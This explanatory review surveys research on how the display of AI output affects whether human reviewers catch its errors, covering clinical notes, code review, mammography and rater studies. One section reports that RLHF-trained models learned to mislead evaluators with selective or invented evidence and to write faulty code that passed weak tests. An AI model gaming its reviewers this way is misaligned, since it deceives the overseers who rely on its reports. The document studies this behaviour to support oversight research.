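# How the presentation of AI output affects whether reviewers catch its errors

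## What reviewers of AI output do, and how they miss errors

People check much of what AI systems produce before anyone acts on it. A doctor reads an AI-drafted letter before sending it, and a programmer reads proposed code before adding it to a product. A reviewer is anyone who looks at an AI output and accepts, corrects or rejects it. How many mistakes a reviewer finds depends on the output, the reviewer's skill and the presentation. Presentation includes whether a suggested answer comes with the material, whether the screen shows a confidence score or a source, which parts stand out, and how much else is waiting for review. Researchers study presentation by keeping the output and its mistakes fixed, changing the display, and counting how many mistakes reviewers catch.

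A transcription error in an orthodontic record shows the difficulty. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of software that writes clinical documents, describes a test of ten speech-recognition systems on narrated orthodontic records. The dictated instruction was to wear a facemask, a frame that pulls the upper jaw forward, for at least 16 hours a day, but one system wrote that it should be worn for at least ten minutes.

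Suppose that line sits in the middle of a fluent draft, and the orthodontist has a minute before the next patient. The line is grammatical, names the right device, and gives a length of time where one is expected. To catch the error, the orthodontist has to notice the number and compare it with something, such as the recording or their own knowledge of the treatment. In simulations, clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, so a minute leaves little time for such checks.

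The software could display the same incorrect sentence in different ways. It could underline the number, put a play button beside it that starts the recording at the right second, or print "98% confidence" above the whole note. The orthodontist's chance of noticing the mistake may depend on which of these it does.

### The kinds of review

The orthodontist's task is clinical sign-off. Software records and transcribes a consultation, a large language model condenses the transcript into a draft note, and the clinician reads and approves the draft before it enters the patient's record. In one study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, this kind of review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

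Clinicians also sign off AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes errors and superfluous details that leave physicians with extra work. Clinicians can still miss errors even when they edit drafts frequently. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians let through two thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

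In code review, a developer reads a proposed set of code changes, called a pull request, and decides whether to merge it. AI agents now open many pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-opened pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. No review was recorded on 61% of them, and AI agents alone had reviewed most of the rest, so a person took part in reviewing about 16%.

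That figure has to be interpreted carefully. In the repositories that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. But among reviewed pull requests, 25% of the human-written ones had only human reviewers, compared with 8% of the AI-written ones. Such data also misses developers who read an agent's code and merge it without commenting, while it counts a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

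Checking pre-filled data labels is a smaller and more repetitive job. A model has already tagged an image or a passage, and an annotator confirms or changes the tag. Fact-checking model answers can be much the same. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, paid raters judged the accuracy of single sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Raters working without AI help searched the web and checked about 25 sentences an hour. In some versions of the experiment, raters also saw a label proposed by an AI assistant, which made the job close to confirming a pre-filled label.

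The newest kind of review is the approval of agent actions. An agent that edits files and runs commands pauses before a step until the user allows it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval. Inattention may not explain the whole gap, since most single commands are harmless and a plan leaves more room for disagreement. In August 2026, Anthropic began letting an automated check make the permission decisions by default instead of the user, starting with its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions.

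### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before language models existed, mostly in aviation and process control. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. Complacency is the related habit of monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works.

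Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes two types of error that the bias leads to. An error of commission happens when a person follows the system's wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary information. For example, a fact-checker might mark a false sentence as accurate because the assistant proposed "accurate". An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an AI tool comments on three lines of a pull request and the developer overlooks a bug in a fourth. Clinical papers also use "omission" for content that an AI draft leaves out, which is a fault in the draft, not the review. Approving a mistake in an AI draft, as in the orthodontic note, is an error of commission because the draft itself is the suggestion.

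Skitka measured both types of error with 80 students in a simulated flight task. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and responded to 100 events over eight trials. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, and only one student followed none.

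Students with the aid did better overall than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right so often. An interface that produces automation bias can therefore still be worth having. The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% or 82% when it was 94%, so too high an opinion of the aid can hardly explain why they followed its wrong directives.

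Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed such studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as the joystick task did. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. If that holds for AI output, telling reviewers to be careful will achieve little, and changing the display is one of the few remaining options.

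What reviewers are thinking is harder to establish. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system in which an aid diagnosed faults. Each reading that could confirm or refute a diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, so the researchers could see who had checked. Their results suggest three ways people come to follow a wrong diagnosis. Some do not open all the readings they need, some see the contradiction but discount it, and others open the readings without taking in what they show, which the researchers compare to "looking-but-not-seeing". In the earlier studies they describe, most people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not checked it properly. A link to the source would help a reviewer who has not looked, but would do much less for one who has looked and seen nothing wrong.

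Complacency and automation bias may not explain every error attributed to them. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warned that complacency "often seems the natural explanation" when the real cause may be a more complicated decision under uncertainty, one that depends on the case, the operator's skill and the design of the tool. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones, using guidance that was right half the time. People followed the guidance about as often when it was labelled as coming from humans as when it was labelled as coming from AI. Some of what is called automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

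### Four routes from presentation to missed errors

The way AI output is displayed can change the result of a review even when the content stays the same. It can affect where reviewers look, how much evidence they demand, how much effort a check takes, and whether they form their own view first. These are working explanations, which the experiments on particular display elements test.

A reviewer has limited attention, and a highlight or a diff (a view that shows only what changed between two versions) draws it to one place and away from others. The orthodontist would probably catch the "ten minutes" error if the software underlined it. If the software underlined the patient's date of birth instead, the orthodontist could well be less likely to catch the error than with no underlining.

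The look of an output can also affect when reviewers decide they have checked enough. In conversation, people judge credibility partly from delays, stumbles and rephrasing. Pearson and colleagues note that AI output usually lacks these cues, so readers may attribute unwarranted confidence to it. Beliefs about the source may instead lead reviewers to require more evidence. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-authored pull requests than for human-authored ones. When doubts remain, 43.9% said they block approval of AI-authored changes, compared with 19.4% for human-authored changes. These are self-reports of intentions and habits, and the review records that Duma and colleagues collected show little sign of such strictness.

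Reviewers can always skip a check, so the effort it takes matters. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat agreement with a wrong AI as a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of checking, and the value to them of a right answer, against the ease of going along. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. On hard mazes, where checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze, explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers. People also accepted fewer when a correct answer paid more. This account would explain why explanations failed to help in earlier studies, where reading them took about as much effort as doing the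 task. It is a weaker guide to real review because a clinical note often can't be checked as quickly and conclusively as a maze.

Reviewers can also miss errors because they see the AI's answer before forming their own. A first answer pulls later judgements towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and a reviewer who sees the AI's answer at once never has an independent view to compare it with. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts clinicians who form hypotheses before consulting the system with clinicians whose judgement is anchored by its output. This is a proposed framework, and Sánchez says that nobody has observed clinicians falling into these two groups. Some experimental evidence supports making people think first. In a study that Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise, measures such as a forced wait before the AI's explanation appeared made people less likely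 to follow wrong predictions, but also less likely to follow right ones, which is a drawback if the AI is usually right.

A single change to a screen can affect reviewers in several ways. The play button beside "ten minutes" makes the number easier to check, but it also draws attention to it. An experiment that compares how many errors reviewers catch with two displays can therefore show that presentation mattered without showing why. To find out why, researchers have to vary the effort of checking and the order of information separately, or record what reviewers open and how long they look at it.

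### Why missed errors matter for AI oversight

Most of these reviews protect the person who will use the output, but some also shape the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then makes the first model more likely to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. A wrong answer that gets past the raters earns the same reward as a correct one. If raters regularly miss one kind of mistake, training can make it more common. Developers also use human judgements to evaluate finished models, and those evaluators can miss the same kind of mistake, so the increase can go unnoticed.

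Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF changed human evaluators' approval of output from small models of that period. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. Across three set-ups, RLHF raised the share of outputs they approved by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one question-answering set-up, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

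The programming result is partly a product of the experiment's design. The researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate evaluators who write only a few simple tests, so weak checking was built into the training. The question-answering set-ups are more worrying because their rewards came from ordinary human judgements. They also show that presentation includes the model's choice of wording and evidence as well as the interface, and that training can shape that choice to suit whatever reviewers fail to check.

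The problem grows as models take on work that their reviewers could not do themselves. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on work that people cannot fully check unaided. Jain and colleagues explain that some researchers prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also refer to checking a very large number of outputs. In their fact-checking task, the AI rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater without help. Many of the proposed methods use AI to assist the human, for instance through a critic model that points out flaws or a debate between models. The reviewer then has to judge a second AI output, with its own mistakes, and someone has to decide how to present it. Jain and colleagues therefore treat getting better reasoning from human raters with AI's help as a human-computer interaction problem.

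## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer detects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong or changes for the worse. A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejected every output unread would catch every error.

Signal detection theory, which comes from mid-twentieth-century research on perception, uses the two rates to separate a reviewer's skill from their readiness to object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study how people oversee AI. They extend it to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, although counting unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness.

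### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. In the simplest version, the impressions from correct and wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is how wrong an output must look before the reviewer objects to it.

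Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out how to calculate such measures. For a reviewer of AI output, the formulas are:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the reviewer objects to correct and wrong outputs equally often. A c of 0 puts the threshold halfway between the two peaks. The reviewer needs a stronger impression than that to object when c is positive, and a weaker one when c is negative.

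Suppose a reviewer checks 100 sentences of AI-drafted notes, 20 of which are wrong, using three different displays. The numbers are invented.

| Display | Errors caught | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain draft | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Draft under a banner warning of mistakes | 17 of 20 (85%) | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 1.79 | −0.14 |
| Draft with a button that plays the recording | 17 of 20 (85%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2.32 | 0.12 |

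The banner and the button have the same catch rate, but only the button makes reviewers better at telling wrong sentences from correct ones. The banner makes them more suspicious of every sentence, so they catch three more errors but also raise ten more false alarms, and d', which measures how well they tell the two kinds of sentence apart, hardly changes. Telling reviewers to be stricter could have had the same effect as the banner without any change to the display.

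More suspicion can still be worth having. In this example, the banner pays off if a missed error does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is easy to believe of a wrong treatment instruction. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a general rule for the best threshold. They call it β*, and it says how many times more likely an impression must be to come from a wrong output than from a correct one before the reviewer should object:

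β* = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (stakes on a correct output ÷ stakes on a wrong output)

The stakes on a correct output are the value of accepting it plus the loss from a false alarm. The stakes on a wrong output are the value of catching it plus the loss from a miss. With 80 correct sentences and 20 wrong ones, the halfway threshold (β* = 1) is best when four times as much is at stake on a wrong sentence as on a correct one. If the AI improves and only one sentence in a hundred is wrong, the best threshold is much higher for the same stakes. A reviewer who follows the rule will then miss a larger share of the errors, even though they are no less careful than before.

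In *To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw the plain advice, and others saw it with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or reworked so that it did not give the answer directly. These changes made people follow bad advice less often, but generally made them follow good advice less often too. The exception was the disclaimer on the logic questions, which helped people choose when to follow the advice. There were only two logic questions, so this result is weak evidence that disclaimers would help elsewhere.

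If the two bell curves differ in width, a change of threshold alone can change the calculated d', and one pair of rates is not enough to detect this. Asking reviewers to rate how sure they are helps, because each step on the rating scale can serve as a separate threshold. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a face-recognition study with 814 volunteers, used a scale from −3 (certain that two photos show different people) to 3 (certain that they show the same person). This gave six pairs of rates instead of one.

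The other problem is small numbers. If a reviewer catches every error, z(100%) is infinite and d' has no value. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared two common corrections, one of which adds 0.5 to each of the four counts. With that correction, a reviewer who catches 5 errors out of 5 gets a catch rate of 5.5 out of 6, or 92%, while one who catches 20 out of 20 gets 98%. Both caught every error, but their scores differ because one had fewer errors to find, so an experiment with a handful of errors per person gives little information about any one reviewer.

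### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

In many studies people give their own answer instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's, so researchers can look separately at the items the AI got right and those it got wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) did this on an unusually large scale, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items from 8 datasets. Raters decided, for instance, whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which proposed answers to a question about a culture were true. Each item received three judgements in each of three conditions, and the most common of the three answers counted as the human answer.

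In one condition, raters worked without AI help. In a second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to test whether seeing alternatives would help raters notice when the model's top answer was wrong. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into subtasks and filled in the ones it had high confidence in. Raters completed the rest and could edit the model's answers. On the culture questions, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers.

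Shi and colleagues use four quantities to compare people with a model:

- **Opportunity** is the share of all items on which the human answer is right and the model's is wrong.
- **Risk** is the share of all items on which the human answer is wrong and the model's is right.
- **q0** is human accuracy on the items the model got wrong.
- **q1** is human accuracy on the items the model got right.

Opportunity is therefore q0 multiplied by the share of items the model gets wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the reviewer has seen the model's answer, q0 is the catch rate and 1 − q1 is the false-alarm rate. With more than two answers, a reviewer can reject the model's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one, so q0 can be lower than the catch rate.

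Sonnet on its own was right on 65.3% of the items, and people without help were right on 62.5%. With the three candidates, human accuracy was 61.7%, which looks like almost no change. The total hides two large changes in opposite directions:

| | No help | Three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy where Sonnet is wrong (q0) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Contribution to the total (q0 × 34.7% of items) | 12.73 points | 7.15 points |
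| Human accuracy where Sonnet is right (q1) | 76.2% | 83.5% |
| Contribution to the total (q1 × 65.3% of items) | 49.76 points | 54.53 points |
| Total human accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The 76.2% is calculated from the other unassisted figures, and the 83.5% is that result plus the 7.3-point rise that Shi and colleagues report. Raters with candidates corrected about 220 fewer of Sonnet's mistakes than raters without them, and gave about 190 more right answers on items Sonnet also got right. Opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, and risk fell from 15.5% to about 10.8%.

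The subtasks produced a similar pattern but a better overall result, with human accuracy rising from 62.5% to 64.5%. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on the items it got right. Anyone looking only at overall accuracy would conclude that the candidates did little harm and the subtasks helped.

Total accuracy becomes even more misleading as the AI improves. If the candidates changed q0 and q1 by the same amounts but the model was right on 95% of items, human accuracy would rise from 74.2% to 80.4%, even though people would correct far fewer of the model's mistakes. When the model is right more than about 69% of the time, this kind of help raises total accuracy by bringing people's answers closer to the model's, although the model alone would be more accurate still.

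Treating q0 as the catch rate and 1 − q1 as the false-alarm rate gives a rough d'. It is rough because some items had more than two answers and the unassisted raters never saw the model's answers. With three candidates, d' fell from about 0.37 to 0.15, so the raters' answers became a less reliable sign of Sonnet's errors, as well as more likely to match its answers. With subtasks, d' rose from about 0.41 to 0.46, which suggests that raters changed mainly by becoming more willing to agree with the model.

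The lost corrections matter because they are what a human reviewer adds. If someone always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unassisted raters, the combination would be right on 78.0% of items: the 65.3% Sonnet got right, plus the 12.7% where Sonnet was wrong and the raters were right. With raters who had seen the candidates, the combination would be right on at most about 72%. The study's automatic rules for choosing between the human and AI answers fell well short of these figures. Across 260 set-ups, the best rule for each scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

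On the robot tasks, raters who miss an error approve a dangerous plan. For detailed unsafe plans, raters were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with three candidates and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so raters had become more willing to approve plans in general. They may also have become worse at telling safe plans from unsafe ones, depending on how much accuracy on safe plans rose.

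Raters rarely chose the correct answer when it was on the screen but Sonnet favoured a wrong one. In these cases, 11% of their choices from the list were correct on the deception items, and 16% on the items that asked which of two AI replies a user had preferred. Random choices from three candidates or fewer would be correct at least 33% of the time. The order was random and the ranking was hidden, so the rationales are the most likely reason raters did worse than chance.

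In one deception item, an assistant told a user they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant said it had no information about that. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive, matching the reference answer. Sonnet's candidate answers included "not deceptive", with the rationale that the assistant had truthfully said it lacked the information. Two of the three raters who saw the candidates chose that answer.

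### How far to trust these comparisons

As far as the study's records show, participants were not randomly assigned to the three conditions. Shi and colleagues recruited for the conditions in separate rounds and describe the differences between them as observational. Some groups were also small. Eleven people made all the unassisted judgements on the robot tasks, compared with 21 who saw candidates and 43 who worked through subtasks. A few unusually careful people among the eleven could account for part of the drop on unsafe plans.

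The researchers also labeled items "model right" or "model wrong" based on an answer the model had given separately, not on the advice raters saw, so a rater could have seen good candidates on a "model wrong" item. The mismatch is worst on the factual search questions and the culture questions, where the benchmarked models could search the web but the assistants could not. On the search questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with three candidates than without help. The assistant's lack of web search may explain more of that drop than the candidate format does.

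Only Sonnet produced candidates and only Gemini produced subtasks, so the results cannot show which format is better. Any difference between the two could come from the format or the model.

Even so, the central pattern appears with both formats, and it does not depend on combining three raters into one vote. Among individual raters, with each dataset given equal weight, accuracy on model-wrong items was 12.6 points lower with candidates and 10.8 points lower with subtasks, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. A randomised experiment that recorded the advice each person saw would show how much of this drop the help itself caused.

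The researchers also found two faults in their own data. On the search questions, the unassisted condition mistakenly included older ratings, giving it about seven votes per question instead of three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the unassisted raters looked better than they were. On the culture questions, the software discarded answers typed in an unexpected format. This removed 25.8% of the unassisted ratings but only 0.08% of those with subtasks, where the interface constrained what people could type. The discarded answers accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on that dataset until the researchers fixed the fault. A display can therefore change the score without affecting anyone's judgement, by changing which answers the software can read.

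### Planted errors and wrong answer keys

To calculate a catch rate, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong. One way is to plant the errors, as Skitka did by having the monitoring aid in her flight simulation give false directives. Researchers can then show the same errors on every display, choose how serious they are and count exactly how many of them reviewers miss. If they also assign reviewers to displays at random, a difference in catch rates is good evidence that one display works better for errors of that kind.

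Peh and colleagues are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, and it includes tasks of this sort. A program inserts errors into the AI's draft after the model has written it. The designers first tried telling the model to state a falsehood, but it refused in all five runs and sometimes explained why, which revealed the plan to plant an error. They based the errors on content that the source does not support and omissions of relevant content, two faults that earlier studies found to be common in machine-written summaries. They also recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, because a test that counts only caught errors rewards people for doubting everything.

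Planted errors are a weaker guide to how many real mistakes a reviewer would catch. An AI's own mistakes often fit the text around them, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained had learned to back wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. A number that a program swaps into a correct paragraph has no such support and may contradict the next sentence. Planted errors also can't show whether reviewers would catch kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant, or how often the AI errs in normal use. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also look harder than usual.

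Participants in online tests could also get a perfect score without reading the material, by pasting it into a chatbot. In trials for the test by Peh and colleagues, the AI model corrected every error in all 15 runs when it had both the draft and the source.

Planting errors in a draft leaves the rest of it unchecked. If the AI made a real mistake in a passage the researchers assumed was correct, a reviewer who catches it is recorded as raising a false alarm. Researchers can instead use the AI's own mistakes and identify them with reference answers, but those answers can also be wrong.

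The answer key used to score reviewers can itself contain errors. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, using solutions from the experts who contributed them. They at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in each of these cases Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50. If a study of reviewers used an answer key with such errors, a reviewer who accepted Astra's correct answer would be recorded as missing an error, and one who wrongly objected would be recorded as catching one.

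Errors in the answer key matter more as AI gets more accurate. Suppose an AI and the answer key are each right on 98% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. About half of the AI's apparent errors would then be errors in the key. A display that helped reviewers recognise the AI's correct answers would lower their measured catch rate on that half.

Shi and colleagues required at least 90% label accuracy from their datasets, so some of their labels may also be wrong. The model judged one AI agent's transcript "suspicious", and raters seemed to follow that verdict, which was scored as wrong. The transcript did contain the data theft that the model had described, but the label seemed to record only whether the agent had succeeded. In the items about preferred replies, the reference answer was the original user's choice, but raters did not see all of the earlier conversation.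 Some of the fall in q0 may therefore come from people who rightly agreed with the model.

Rechecking the items where the AI and the answer key disagree, as the physicists did, removes many of the key's mistakes. It misses items where both give the same wrong answer, so a reviewer who catches one of those errors is still scored as raising a false alarm.

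## Drafts and suggested answers

In one of the test cases that Biro and colleagues gave to primary care physicians, a child showed textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The AI-drafted reply attributed the symptoms to a stomach virus. Five of the 20 physicians noticed the error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

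A physician who reads that draft before thinking about the case may anchor on the stomach virus and then look for symptoms that support it. Vomiting would seem to, since it fits a virus as well as it fits ketoacidosis. Disagreeing with the draft also takes more work than accepting it with a single click, because the physician has to work out the right advice and write it.

Survey researchers have studied a similar problem in work without AI. In dependent verification, a second clerk checks how the first clerk sorted people's written answers into categories, with the first clerk's choices in view. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies their findings to AI. Checkers save effort, rely on rules of thumb, go easy on a source they like, and expect a suggestion to follow some logic. The paper also cites earlier work on language data, in which mistakes were more systematic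 when people checked pre-filled labels than when they labeled from scratch. A second reviewer who sees the same suggestion may therefore miss the same error, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings, and saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

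| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 misleading cases, inexperienced radiologists averaged two or three correct ratings, and very experienced ones averaged five or six.

There are good reasons not to expect such large effects in a hospital. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its errors. Twelve wrong suggestions in 40 is a high error rate, and the ten correct ones at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. That error rate could also have weakened their trust, because it gave attentive readers many chances to become suspicious. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a reason to investigate further, and concludes that the evidence does not establish how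 large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, because it compares cases where the AI's suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong. Measuring each effect separately requires readings of the same images without AI.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Because the nine readers were spread over three groups, the last result may only show that a few people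 were careful.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, people who saw no AI suggestions made fewer wrong decisions on the questions the AI got wrong than people who saw its suggestions. When the AI gave only a label, crowdworkers made more of these errors than tutors did. Expertise therefore seems to offer some protection, although the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still gave wrong ratings on more than half of the misleading cases.

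Some of the harm may come from reviewers spending less time looking. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The readers also spent less time looking at those cases. Similarly, in a life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues, some participants accepted a diagnosis without opening all the readings they needed to check it.

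### Errors in drafted text

A radiologist reviewing a BI-RADS suggestion has a single claim to agree or disagree with, while someone reviewing a drafted letter may have to find the wrong claim among dozens that are mostly correct.

In the study by Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), each physician had 18 drafts to review, edit and send. Four contained serious errors: the missed ketoacidosis, a typo in a medicine's name, outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, and a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four.

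Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least four others edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that used edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those edited drafts as successes.

In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. But nobody answered the same messages without a draft, so the study can't show how many errors the drafts caused. A physician writing from scratch might also have missed the ketoacidosis.

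Clinicians in ordinary practice can also ignore a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 health professionals at a New York health system through audit logs and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. If clinicians discard the drafts that look wrong, fewer bad drafts reach patients than the simulation suggests, but the ones that do would be those whose errors are hardest to see.

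A trial in a paediatric emergency department, posted on medRxiv in October 2026, studied the review of real patients' discharge documents. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive documents that staff assembled from standard templates or that a language model drafted first. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

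Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap, but the abbreviation errors would be weaker evidence if many of them were the same wrong expansion repeated.

The missed errors did no obvious harm. The researchers rated no discrepancy in the final records for physicians as serious, and families in both groups understood the documents about equally well. But although none of the 58 AI-assisted cases had a serious error, the true rate could still be up to about 5%.

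### Additions, substitutions and omissions

An unsupported addition can conflict with what the doctor remembers. If a draft mentions asthma when nobody discussed it, that will probably surprise a doctor who has just examined the child.

When a draft expands an abbreviation wrongly, the error appears where the doctor expects a phrase. For example, a doctor might write "MS" for morphine sulfate, and the draft might expand it to "magnesium sulfate". Both are real medicines, and the sentence reads normally either way. The doctor also knows what "MS" meant and may read that meaning into the text, as people do when proofreading their own writing.

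An omission leaves nothing odd on the page, so to notice one, the doctor has to remember what the document should contain and see that it is missing. The ketoacidosis draft, for example, was an ordinary reply about a stomach virus that omitted the urgent warning the case needed.

Omissions were also common, at least in older models. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) tests GPT-4 on summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of these summaries, 47% left out relevant information, 42% included invented information, and 10% reported information inaccurately. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to current drafts.

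Editing can even make a document less complete. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote 300 notes by hand and 300 by editing AI drafts. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave the unedited drafts 4.34 for completeness, the edited notes 4.23, and the notes written by hand 4.03. The drafts helped, but the physicians seem to have removed more useful detail than they added.

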